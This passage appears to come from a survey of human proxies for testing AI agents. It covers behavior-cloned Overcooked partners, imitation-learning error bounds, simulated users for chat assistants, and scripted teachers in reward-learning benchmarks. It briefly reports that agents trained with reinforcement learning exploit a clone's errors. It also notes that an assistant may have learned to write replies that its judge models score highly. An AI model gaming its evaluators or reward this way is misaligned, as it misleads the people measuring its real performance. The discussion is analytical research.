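Small human studies also give imprecise results. In Liang and colleagues' study, half of the participants described themselves as Overcooked novices, and people's scores rose as they played more games. Randomizing the order of the agents keeps this from favoring any of them, but the variation in skill and practice still adds noise. In Counter Circuit, GAMMA improved the maximum-entropy agent's average score from 76.2 to 81.1, but the standard error of that 4.9-point difference is about 2.8. If the true difference is 4.9, a study would need roughly two and a half times as many games to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even before correcting for testing several agents.

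Older results in the same paper give a rough idea of how stable a human ranking is. Liang and colleagues include a table of human scores that they mark as outdated, and six agents appear in both that table and the new one. Some scores changed by as much as 20 points, or one soup per game, but in each kitchen only two adjacent agents swapped places, for a Spearman coefficient of 0.94. The agents or the participants may also have changed between the two tables. Still, the comparison suggests that a human ranking can be quite stable within one laboratory, and that a proxy with a coefficient of 0.60 has room to improve.

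Rankings agree less between laboratories. People scored higher with GAMMA than with the maximum-entropy agent in both of Liang and colleagues' kitchens. But when Kang and colleagues tested with people in five kitchens, games with the maximum-entropy agent averaged 2.1 deliveries and games with GAMMA averaged 1.4. Kang and colleagues trained their own versions of both methods, so the agents differed as well as the people. A shared proxy would not remove this problem, but it would make weak versions easier to identify if laboratories released their trained agents.

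The best case for screening agents in simulation comes from one that scored poorly with people. In the older results, one version of GAMMA had both of its networks adjusted to a small set of human games, and another had only its decoder adjusted. In Multi-strategy Counter, the first averaged 34 points with people and the second averaged 104. Liang and colleagues note that the first had also performed poorly with simulated partners, so a few minutes of simulation could have kept it out of the human study.

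## How a clone behaves with an agent it has never met

Researchers often judge a clone by how well it predicts recorded human actions, as Carroll and colleagues and Dizdarević and colleagues did. But a clone used as a test partner has the harder task of responding as a person would to an agent that nobody in the recordings played with, and it can fail at this even if it predicts well. These failures can make an agent look worse or better than it is.

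### Compounding errors

As the Hanabi clones showed, one odd move by a clone tends to lead to more. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the clone acts differently from the person in the situations the person reaches. If J is the expected total cost, then

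J(clone) ≤ J(person) + T²ε

The chance that the clone departs from the person's behavior at some point is at most Tε. In the worst case, it then incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε.

If a clone has an independent 1% chance of making an error at each step of a 400-step game, the length that Carroll and colleagues used, it finishes without an error only 0.99⁴⁰⁰ = 1.8% of the time. On average, about 300 of the 400 steps come after the first error.

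For this clone, T = 400 steps and ε = 0.01, so the bound T²ε is 1,600, four times the highest cost the game allows. Because the cost cannot exceed T, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. At 400 steps, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25%.

Large losses are still possible. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. Suppose the model errs 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous item. If it must instead predict from its own previous output, one mistake makes the following outputs wrong too, until a second mistake cancels the first. By the paper's formula, the expected number of wrong outputs over 400 steps is then about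 176, compared with 4 if the model is always given the correct previous item.

Mistakes in Overcooked are usually easier to recover from, because a chef who steps the wrong way can step back. Ross and colleagues show that the clone's extra loss is at most uTε if the person could recover from any single wrong action while losing no more than u. With u = 5, the 1% clone would lose at most 20. However, ε here is the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches, which a test on held-out human games doesn't measure.

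Later theory is more favorable to cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes cloning with the logarithmic loss, the cross-entropy loss that researchers use to fit human proxies, assuming the model can represent the demonstrator exactly. If the demonstrator follows one fixed rule that always gives the same action in the same situation, the clone's shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the demonstrator acts with some randomness, the shortfall can still grow with the square of the length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, clones of trained programs did not fall further behind on longer tasks after the researchers adjusted the rewards for length. People are less consistent than those programs, and a small network without memory can't represent them exactly, so the better result gives little reassurance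 about human proxies.

### A new partner changes the game

All these results compare the clone with the person in the environment where that person was recorded. In a two-player game, that environment includes the partner. Replacing the human partner with an agent changes which situations arise, so even a clone that makes no errors on the recordings may act unlike a person.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, prove a result of this kind for a mediator that recommends actions to a group, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The mediator learns from recordings of an expert mediator. In the game they construct, it matches the expert perfectly as long as everyone follows the recommendations. If one participant deviates, the game reaches a situation absent from the recordings, which the learned mediator may handle badly. The participant can then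 gain more by deviating than they could have under the expert, and the difference grows in proportion to the length of the game, even with unlimited recordings of the same kind.

The data used to train human proxies has the same gap, even though a proxy is a player rather than a mediator and an unfamiliar agent might not be pursuing its own interests. Recordings of two people can't show what either would do if their partner did something that no recorded player did. Strengthening a clone with reinforcement learning, as in the Hanabi proxies, doesn't fill that gap.

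Tang and colleagues show that a learner can avoid the problem if its recordings cover every situation that could arise, or if it can ask the expert about new ones. Ross and colleagues had used the second idea in their DAgger algorithm. The learner acts, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken, and the learner trains again on the old and new data. Carroll and colleagues suggest a version for human models, in which researchers periodically record people playing with the current agent and retrain the clone.

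This makes sense for a partner model, since one laboratory is improving one agent. It is less practical for a shared test partner, because each unfamiliar agent might require new recordings, and scores from before and after the partner is updated would not be comparable. A laboratory that has already paid people to play with its agent can also just report their scores.

### Two habits in one clone

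Blending different people's habits can also make a clone much slower than any of them. Suppose half the players in a loop-shaped kitchen always walk clockwise and the other half always walk counterclockwise. A clone whose only input is the player's position gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 0.69 per step, the lowest any model with the same input can achieve. If the pot is six steps away in both directions, every real player gets there in six steps. The clone chooses a direction again at each step, so it keeps turning back and needs 36 steps on average.

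How much a clone dithers between directions depends on its inputs. The Overcooked clones of Carroll and colleagues also received the direction a player was facing as input, so they could learn that a player facing clockwise tends to keep going clockwise. But a player who has just picked up an onion is facing the dispenser, regardless of which way they came. A clone without memory has to choose a direction again at that point, so it may walk clockwise on one trip and counterclockwise on the next.

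A clone that varies its direction from trip to trip would be realistic if individual people did the same. Carroll and colleagues did report that people in Coordination Ring had no preference for one direction. But if half of the people always went clockwise and the other half always went counterclockwise, an agent that only walks clockwise would suit the first half and get in the way of the second half on every trip. With the clone, it would run into trouble on about half the trips in every game. The average score might be the same, but a tester would not learn that half of the agent's future partners would find it hard to work with.

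Memory helps here because it lets a model take the same direction on a player's second trip as on the first. GAMMA's partner models even keep one style for a whole game.

### Agents that learn the clone's mistakes

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that raises the score with the current partner, including behavior that works only because the partner is a flawed model. Carroll and colleagues warn that it "will exploit" a clone's errors in unfamiliar situations. Their clones, for instance, move at random when stuck. An agent could learn to stand in a clone's way until the clone moves away, but a person might wait for the agent to move. As Liang and colleagues warned, the risk is greatest for agents that practiced with a clone similar to the one used to test them.

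An agent can benefit from a proxy's errors even if it never trained with that proxy. Suppose a laboratory builds 20 versions of an agent, all of which would score the same with people, and picks the one that scores highest with the proxy. If the errors in the proxy's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across versions, the chosen version will on average appear about 19 points better than a typical one. Playing more games with the proxy would not reduce this error, since it doesn't come from luck in individual games.

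A second proxy, trained on different recordings and with a different kind of network, would expose some of these false improvements. It would not expose those that depend on mistakes both proxies share, such as failing to adapt to a partner.

### People who adapt

Rigid agents tend to score lower with a clone that never adapts than they would with people. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues always carried a finished soup along the same path to the serving counter, even when a person was standing in the corner it passed through. Real players noticed this during the game and kept out of the way. If each collision delayed a pair by 10 steps and the agent delivered eight soups, a partner who never learned would lose 80 steps, a fifth of the game, while one who learned after two deliveries would lose only 20.

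Carroll and colleagues suspect that people adapting to the agents narrowed the human-aware agent's lead in the user study, because the self-play agents had more odd habits for people to get used to. The human-aware agent also could not learn to take advantage of a partner who adapts, because it trained with a clone that did not adapt.

Defenders of proxies can reply that only some clones have this limitation. A clone with memory can take its partner's past actions into account, so its behavior can change during a game even though its weights stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues themselves propose using recurrent networks or an explicit model of how people learn, and the Hanabi clones already have memory.

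*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) provides some support for this reply. In the study, 32 people watched either a household robot or a simulated self-driving car attempt two tasks. Random assignment determined which kind of task each person saw and whether the machine succeeded at both or failed at both. Before and after watching, participants rated how much they trusted the machine to perform three other tasks.

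The researchers then predicted the ratings of people whose data they had held back. On the household tasks, a model that assumed constant trust was off by an average of 0.249 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that raised or lowered a single level of trust after each success or failure was off by 0.182, and the best model, which also considered how similar the tasks were, was off by 0.158. On the driving tasks, the three models' errors were 0.266, 0.208 and 0.172, respectively. Tracking what a person had seen improved the predictions, although a trust rating after two demonstrations is much simpler to predict than a partner's actions over a whole game.

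Memory also can't make up for situations missing from the recordings. A clone trained on games played by pairs of people can learn how they adjust to each other, but those games may include nobody who adapts as little as a self-play agent. The clone would need recordings of people playing with such a partner to learn how they cope with one.

### Observed and assigned moves

Even recordings that contain the right moves can mislead, because they show the results of those moves only in situations where people chose to make them. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of negotiation, where people may concede when they already expect agreement. A model trained on their conversations would learn that concessions come before agreement, but not whether a concession would help in a different situation.

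Let h be the conversation history, a the next move, and Y the other person's response. Recordings let researchers estimate P(Y | h, a), the probability of each response when a person chose move a after history h. An agent choosing its own move needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the probability of each response if the agent makes move a after history h, whether or not the circumstances would have led a person to make it.

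The acceptance rate after a concession in recorded negotiations can differ a great deal from the rate when concessions are made at random. Suppose half of all counterparts are ready to agree and accept 90% of offers, while the other half are reluctant and accept 10%. A concession doesn't change either rate. Experienced negotiators can sense who is ready, although the transcript doesn't show it, and they make concessions to 80% of the ready counterparts and 20% of the reluctant ones. In the recordings, people accept 74% of offers with a concession and 26% of offers without one. If a coin flip decided when to concede, people would accept 50% of offers with or without a concession.

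We can answer the second question from recordings only if the history includes whatever influenced both the move and the response, the move is well defined, and the data contain enough examples of it. The first assumption is more plausible in Overcooked than in conversation, since the players cannot talk and most of what they know about each other comes from what happened on the screen. A clone that is given only the current situation lacks much of this information. For an unfamiliar agent, the lack of examples is probably the bigger problem.

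People may also treat a program differently from a person. Participants in the 2019 user study knew their partners would be AI agents, which may be why some participants were obstructive. Recordings of human pairs would not show this reaction.

### The audit by Jiang and Wang

Jiang and Wang checked how often researchers test forecasts of how people respond to assigned moves. They collected 113 works from 1999 to 2026 on predicting or interacting with other agents, including a few on models of the physical world. They could classify the main evaluation in 106 of them.

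| What the main evaluation measures | Works |
|---|---|
| What another agent thinks or feels now | 25 |
| Whether the system achieves its goal | 40 |
| What follows actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responds to an action that the system or experimenter selected | 9 |

The test requires researchers to measure a person's response and compare it with a forecast that takes the selected action into account and uses only information available at the time of the choice. Two of the nine works, all of which come from robotics or tutoring, did this: the trust study by Soh and colleagues and a study of an educational game. Both assigned the actions at random. Jiang and Wang also read every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that met the standard.

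They classify the 2019 Overcooked study under "achieving a goal". They acknowledge that Carroll and colleagues scored predictions of human actions on held-out data, but object that the clones made those predictions from the game state alone. The study therefore did not test whether a prediction changes correctly with the agent's proposed move.

That objection is slightly too strict for Overcooked. The players move simultaneously, so a person can react to an agent's move only after it has changed the situation, and the clone sees that change too. But the objection is fair more broadly, because the study never compared how people responded to two different moves from the same starting point. Other coordination studies provide less evidence on this question. According to the audit, neither Strouse and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues reported how accurately any model predicted a partner's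 actions.

The audit is more reliable evidence of what researchers have left untested than of how common the gap is. Jiang and Wang found both qualifying studies only through a later search for such cases, so they could have missed others. A language model proposed the classifications, and one author, who knew the hypothesis, reviewed them all. A second author, who did not see those decisions, checked the decisive cases and identified the same two studies. For works that are not about language models, the counts cover only the main evaluation.

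### Better predictions and a worse policy

The educational-game study also shows that better predictions of people don't always lead to better decisions. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) wanted to keep more players engaged in Refraction, an online game about fractions. At up to six points in the game, a program chose which concept each player would meet next. The researchers first collected data from about 11,300 players, for whom the program chose at random among the permitted concepts.

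They then fitted models that represent a player as being in one of several hidden states, and used each model to derive a policy for choosing concepts. As the number of states rose from 5 to 20, the models predicted the behavior of held-out players more accurately. But the estimated reward of the resulting policies, based on how many concepts players completed, peaked sharply at 10 states. Overfitting can't explain the decline, because predictions for held-out players kept improving.

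Mandel and colleagues explain that a model's likelihood depends on how well it predicts everything it observes, including details that don't matter to the decision. A tea-making robot could achieve a high likelihood by modeling the exact temperature of cool water, although all that matters for making tea is whether the water is boiling. An Overcooked clone could similarly lower its loss by predicting when people pause, without getting better at predicting whether they will make way for a partner.

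The decline in reward is an estimate, since the researchers did not try out the policies from the larger models on live players. They used importance sampling, which takes the recorded players whose random sequence of concepts matches what a new policy would have chosen. It weights each player's reward by

w = π(a₁, …, aₜ) / q(a₁, …, aₜ)

Here π is the probability that the new policy would choose the concepts the player received up to that point, and q is the probability that the random policy would. The estimate is correct on average but can vary widely. In a live test with 2,000 players, the policy that had looked best, which came from a 10-state model, earned 32% more reward than random choice (p = .002) or the order the game's designers had chosen.

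Importance sampling, which needs no model of people, can replace a human proxy in Refraction because the sequences are short. Even there, the game allowed 560 fixed orders of concepts, so the full dataset had only about 20 players for each. In Overcooked, by contrast, a player chooses among six actions 400 times, so practically no recorded game would match everything a new agent would have done.

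### The proposed experiment

Jiang and Wang propose, but have not yet run, a direct test for a negotiation assistant. They would choose one turn in each participant's negotiation by a rule fixed in advance and write two complete messages for it, one that concedes an item and one that repeats the offer with a justification. The program would send one of the two, chosen with equal probability, word for word, and they would record whether the participant accepts in the next turn.

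Before the random choice, three models would forecast the probability of acceptance. One would use only the conversation so far, another only which message the program might send, and the full model both. The researchers would train the models on data from other participants and then leave them unchanged until the test.

They would score each forecast p̂ by its squared error, (p̂ − Y)², where Y is 1 if the participant accepts and 0 otherwise. If the participant accepts, a full-model forecast of 0.7 has an error of 0.09, while a simpler model's forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.25, which is 0.16 higher. To pass, the full model must have a lower average error than both simpler models, and the 95% confidence interval for each difference (the simpler model's error minus the full model's) must be entirely above zero. Beating the model that ignores the message shows that knowing the message improves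 the forecast. The full model must also beat the model that ignores the conversation, to show that it has learned more than which message people accept more often.

Missing replies could distort the result, because people who drop out may differ from those who answer. Jiang and Wang would score each missing reply both as an acceptance and as a refusal, then report the best and worst possible averages.

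Researchers could test an Overcooked clone in much the same way. At a chosen moment, the agent would take one of two routes at random, and the researchers would compare the person's next steps with forecasts from the clone and from a version of the clone that cannot see the agent's route. Each participant would contribute only one result, so the study would need many people. But a laboratory could run it once for each proxy instead of once for each agent. To detect compounding errors, the researchers would also need to let the clone keep playing from its own predictions and check whether it still behaves like a person many steps later.

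## Language models as simulated users

Researchers who build chat assistants cannot test every new version with people either, so a second language model usually plays the user. Some of these simulated users are ordinary assistant models prompted to act as a customer or a student. Others are trained to predict the messages that real users wrote. Only the second kind is a human proxy in the strict sense, because it is trained by behavior cloning, with words in place of moves.

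### Cloning the user's side of a conversation

In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues trained a model called UserLM-8b on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The model learned to write the user's messages, whereas developers normally train a model to write the assistant's replies. It generated each message from the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted, and it also learned to end the conversation where the user had stopped.

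The researchers measured the fit with perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token (a word or part of a word). A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/7 has a perplexity of 7. On conversations from a different collection, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for a prompted assistant model of the same size.

Models prompted to act as users also fail to stay in role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided answering its own question only 39% of the time, compared with 94% for UserLM-8b.

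### Lower scores and realistic scores

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 math and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks, so the experiment can't show which score is closer to what GPT-4o would get with real users. UserLM-8b revealed less of the required information than the GPT-4o user did, and it often added constraints of its own, such as a ban on certain programming functions. Both behaviors could make an assistant fail, regardless of how human the messages sounded.

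*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in a different setting, τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer service agent changes flights or handles returns under a company's rules. In 165 tasks, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer, always with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with prompted models. The prompted models were easier to serve, partly because they were more forthcoming and patient. GPT-4o was also more polite, with 49% of its messages rated polite, compared with 15% of people's.

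The agent did worse with UserLM-8b and three other specialized models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following detailed role instructions, not to greater realism. They also scored similarity to people from 0 to 100 by averaging four measures of behavior, one of task outcomes and one of ratings. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, the best prompted model scored 76.0, and people compared with other people scored 92.7.

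This is a poor result for a trained simulated user, but it doesn't settle whether training on recordings works. UserLM-8b is small and learned from general chat, so playing a customer with account details and a list of requests was probably unlike its training data. Nobody in the study trained a model on recorded customer service conversations.

Later simulated users that were trained fit people's writing better, but not every aspect of their behavior. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their largest conventionally trained user had a perplexity of 3.3 on people's writing, compared with 15.3 for a prompted model of the same size (lower is better). Yet it was barely better at criticizing the assistant when a real user would, with an F1 score of 73.8 compared with 72.4. (F1 is high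 only if a model catches most real complaints and raises few false ones.) A larger prompted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 79.0, but Gemini had labeled the complaints in the data and judged the simulated messages, which may have favored it.

### Assistants trained with each kind of user

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to the 2019 Overcooked study. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. They built the prompted and trained simulated users from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

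In the human study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn. They preferred the assistant that had practiced with a trained simulated user to the original assistant 58.1% of the time, and to the one that had practiced with a prompted simulated user 57.3% of the time. They preferred the assistant that had practiced with the prompted user to the original 50.6% of the time, so that practice had no detectable benefit.

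The researchers also tested the assistants with simulated users, and two language models scored the conversations from 0 to 100:

| Test user | Original assistant | Practiced with prompted user | Practiced with trained user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Trained user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second trained user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two practiced assistants look equally good when tested with the prompted user, but differ by almost ten points when tested with the trained users. The second trained user is the fairer test because it learned from later conversations with other assistants and because none of the assistants had practiced with it.

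Evaluations with both trained users therefore favored the assistant that people preferred. But they also scored the assistant that had practiced with the prompted user 12 points above the original, although people did not notice an improvement. The two judge models may explain this gap, because they had also supplied the reward during training and the assistant could have learned to write responses that they score highly. Overcooked avoids this problem because the game calculates the score by counting soups.

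Using a larger simulator helped only if the simulator had been trained on recordings. On a benchmark of real user requests, an assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator of this kind beat the original assistant 75% of the time, up from 68% with the 14-billion-parameter version. Larger simulators that were only prompted brought no significant gain.

### Average scores and written instructions

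Tests with a simulated user can give nearly the right average success rate for an agent but the wrong rates for individual tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero successes in five runs to five, so the simulated average was 50%. With participants in the United States, the same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. But the average error within a level was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

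Part of the first difference probably comes from how the researchers picked the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five runs in a row 33% of the time, so the agent could probably sometimes complete some of the tasks in the lowest group. Task selection cannot easily explain the second difference, because the simulated success rate over all the retail tasks was about 68%, so chance alone should have raised the 60% group's success rate.

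The simulated customer also represented speakers of African American Vernacular English less accurately than speakers of Standard American English, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tests whether simulated customers follow written instructions that specify what the customer knows, what they want and when they may reveal it. For each task, a language model turns these instructions into four to eight pass-or-fail criteria. The fidelity score is the share of conversations in which the simulated customer passes every criterion that applies.

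One study tested seven users, simulated by prompted language models, with the same agent on 375 tasks. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the user. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the user had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. When the user did this, the agent succeeded about as often, but in successful conversations it made about one fewer lookup or action on average. The success rate therefore did not reflect that the agent had done less of the work the task was meant to test.

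Jain and Sandhu warn against treating a simulated user's fidelity to its instructions as realism. One simulated customer broke the rules by opening with a name and phone number, as many real customers do. A simulated user that followed every rule could still write unlike any real customer. The fidelity score is also imperfect. The same model wrote and graded the criteria, and 23 of the 54 conversations in which the user skipped a required action still passed every criterion.

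### People in place of the model

Prompted models have resembled people more closely where the person's job is to follow instructions. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a home in which an assistant sees through a person's smart glasses and guides them through chores or a search for lost objects. A language model usually plays the person, choosing from 36 kinds of command, such as "grab" and "open". To check this setup, the researchers had three people play the role on 36 tasks. The table shows how many tasks each assistant helped them complete.

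| Assistant | With each of four models | With each of three people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13, 15, 13, 13 | 15, 16, 15 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9, 9, 8, 9 | 10, 11, 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8, 9, 11, 10 | 8, 11, 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8, 8, 5, 7 | 8, 8, 7 |

No assistant's total varied by more than three tasks, or 8.3 percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with every partner and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last or tied for last, while the order of the middle two varied. Four assistants are too few for a strong test of rank agreement, but the results for individual tasks also matched. With Claude Fable 5.1 as the assistant, the model used in the main benchmark and a person had the same outcome on 84.3% of tasks on average, compared with 85.2% for two people.

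The setup removed many of the ways people could have differed from the model. They acted through the simulator's commands, and its software handled walking and grasping. Their role was to follow the assistant's guidance rather than their own plans. The agreement between people and the model is good evidence that a prompted model can stand in for someone following instructions in this simulator, but much weaker evidence that it can stand in for people at home who get distracted or ignore advice.

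### Checks against known human behavior

Another way to validate a simulated person is to check whether it reproduces the known human result of an experiment. In *Rel-A.I.* (2025), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, 50 people read the start of an AI agent's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The study reported how often they relied on it for five subject areas and three levels of expressed certainty.

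Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the questions to prompted open models. The best of them, Mistral Small, relied more on confident answers than on doubtful ones, as people did, but the difference was too small. Averaged over the subjects, people relied on 87% of confident answers and 9% of doubtful ones, while the model relied on 43% and 11%.

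The model did badly on the smaller differences between subject areas. When the wording was confident, people relied on mathematics answers 6.8 points more often than on law answers. The model predicted a difference of 9.8 points, an error of 3.0. Its average error over all 30 such comparisons was 8.3 points, while assuming no difference between subject areas would give an average error of 4.6. A fresh sample of 50 people would be off by about 3.5 points, according to a calculation that treats every choice as independent. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

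Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, extend this approach to 45 hypotheses from 12 published experiments. They scored only hypotheses that later human research supports. One is that people offer more money when the recipient can reject the offer than when the recipient has no say. The researchers gave ten models the original tasks, repeated the original statistical tests, and scored the agreement on each test as

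agreement = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

Here h₊, h₋ and h₀ are the probabilities, given the human data, that the effect is positive, negative or absent, and the a values are the same probabilities given the simulated data. If the human values are 0.95, 0 and 0.05 and the simulated ones are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, the agreement is 0.57 + 0 + 0.015 = 0.585.

Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. Telling a model to act as a human participant did not reliably help, and adding a life story improved some results and worsened others.

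Repeating published human experiments with simulated participants shows which human tendencies the simulation lacks. If the original experiment assigned its conditions at random, the comparison also tests how the simulated participants respond to assigned actions, but only as group averages. Many of these experiments are famous, however, and the models were probably trained on descriptions of them. A match may therefore reflect memorization of the published result, so a mismatch is more informative.

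### Cloned partners in games and robotics

Several of these findings should apply to cloned partners too, because they don't depend on language. The same agent can score very differently with different test partners, as happened in Hanabi, and an accurate average can hide large errors in opposite directions.

Prompted users tend to make an assistant look too good, probably because developers trained the underlying models to be helpful. Overcooked clones that get stuck make an agent look worse than it is, so a tester who assumed that every simulated person makes the test too easy would misread a low score with such a clone.

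The success of trained user models is also only limited evidence for small clones. UserLM-8b started from a model pretrained on a vast amount of text, then learned from hundreds of thousands of conversations, all with an AI assistant. The 2019 Overcooked clones started from random weights and learned from a few games between people. General knowledge from text may help a model reply sensibly to an unusual message, but it includes much less about how long a person waits in a narrow kitchen before stepping aside.

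That gap matters even more in robotics. A robot that hands someone a cup has to adjust to their reach, grip and timing, which the software handled in InteractiveWorld. A prompted model that follows spoken guidance well may be useless for testing such a robot, while a model cloned from recorded handovers would at least include the relevant movements.

The method of testing one hypothesis at a time would transfer more easily. For Overcooked, researchers could check each clone separately for three habits found in the 2019 user study: people use both pots, walk both ways around the loop, and learn to keep out of a rigid partner's path. A clone without memory might pass the first two checks but would fail the third.

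## Scripted teachers in reward-learning benchmarks

An agent that has to learn what a person wants needs a teacher to answer its questions. In reward-learning benchmarks, the teacher is usually a script that looks up the true rewards of two short clips of behavior and chooses between them by a fixed rule, and the agent receives only the choice.

### Known rewards and adjustable faults

The main advantage of a scripted teacher is that researchers know the true reward, so they can measure how much of it an agent earns. If a robot trained on a person's choices walks with a limp, researchers cannot tell whether it learned badly or the person didn't mind the limp.

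With a script, researchers can also change one fault at a time by an exact amount, which they could not do with human volunteers. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, used a teacher that answered a fixed share of questions wrongly to train a simulated robot arm to press a button. With an existing learning method, the arm succeeded 16.0% of the time when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 2.3% of the time when 15% were wrong. Another laboratory can also repeat the test with the same script, without recruiting anyone.

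*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for these reasons. They say human input would be ideal but is too slow for comparing algorithms. They also consider it unrealistic to test only with a teacher that never errs, as earlier studies had done. In their four tasks, two simulated robots learn to walk, and a robot arm learns to press a button and to sweep an object into a hole. They divide an agent's score by that of an agent trained on the true reward, much as Wang and colleagues divide by the best response's score in Overcooked.

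### How B-Pref's teacher answers

The teacher receives two clips, A and B, each H steps long. If neither clip reaches a minimum total reward, it skips the question. If the totals are nearly equal, it declares a tie. Otherwise it chooses at random, preferring A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(β · R_A) / (exp(β · R_A) + exp(β · R_B)), where R = Σₜ γ^(H−t) · rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and R is the clip's discounted return. The rationality β controls how consistently the teacher prefers the clip with the higher return. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and at very high values it always chooses the clip with the higher return. A discount γ below 1 gives more weight to later steps, as if the teacher mainly remembered how the clip ended. With γ = 0.9, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about two-thirds of the weight. Finally, the program reverses the answer with probability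 ε to imitate accidental mistakes.

Suppose two clips have returns of 3 and 2, and β is 1. The teacher prefers the better clip with probability e³/(e³ + e²) ≈ 0.73. If it also reverses 10% of its answers, it chooses the better clip with probability 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. The first term is the chance that it prefers the better clip and keeps its answer, and the second is the chance that it prefers the other clip and reverses its answer.

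The benchmark's standard teachers have at most one of these faults each:

| Teacher | β | γ | ε | Special rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | infinite | 1 | 0 | none |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Mistaken | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | none |
| Short-sighted | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | none |
| Skipping | infinite | 1 | 0 | skips if both clips are poor |
| Tie-declaring | infinite | 1 | 0 | declares close pairs equal |

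Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, with ten runs of each. Both did fairly well when the answers were correct but often did badly with the random and mistake-prone teachers. With a four-legged robot, the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the perfect one. This would have been hard to discover with human teachers, because their habits occur together.

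The random teacher is an easier test than it looks because both algorithms fit a reward function on the assumption that the teacher follows the formula above with β = 1 and γ = 1, and the random teacher does exactly that. The human-aware agent of 2019 had a similar advantage when it was tested with a clone much like the one it had trained with.

The same β also produces different error rates in tasks with different reward scales. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, the returns of 3 and 2 would become 30 and 20, and the teacher that chose correctly 73% of the time would almost never err.

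### Human and scripted answers in 2017

Before B-Pref, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the first large comparison of scripted teachers with people in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task and then compared clips lasting one or two seconds, usually taking three to five seconds per answer. A perfect scripted teacher answered the same kind of question.

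In most of the robotics tasks, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones, so 700 human answers were about as useful as 350 to 700 scripted ones. Human answers worked significantly better in Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", which apparently helped it learn. The true reward also included a simple bonus for staying upright, but this was less useful.

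In most of the Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of scripted answers, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer scripted answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human answers were sometimes less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate their answers on a narrow part of the game. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

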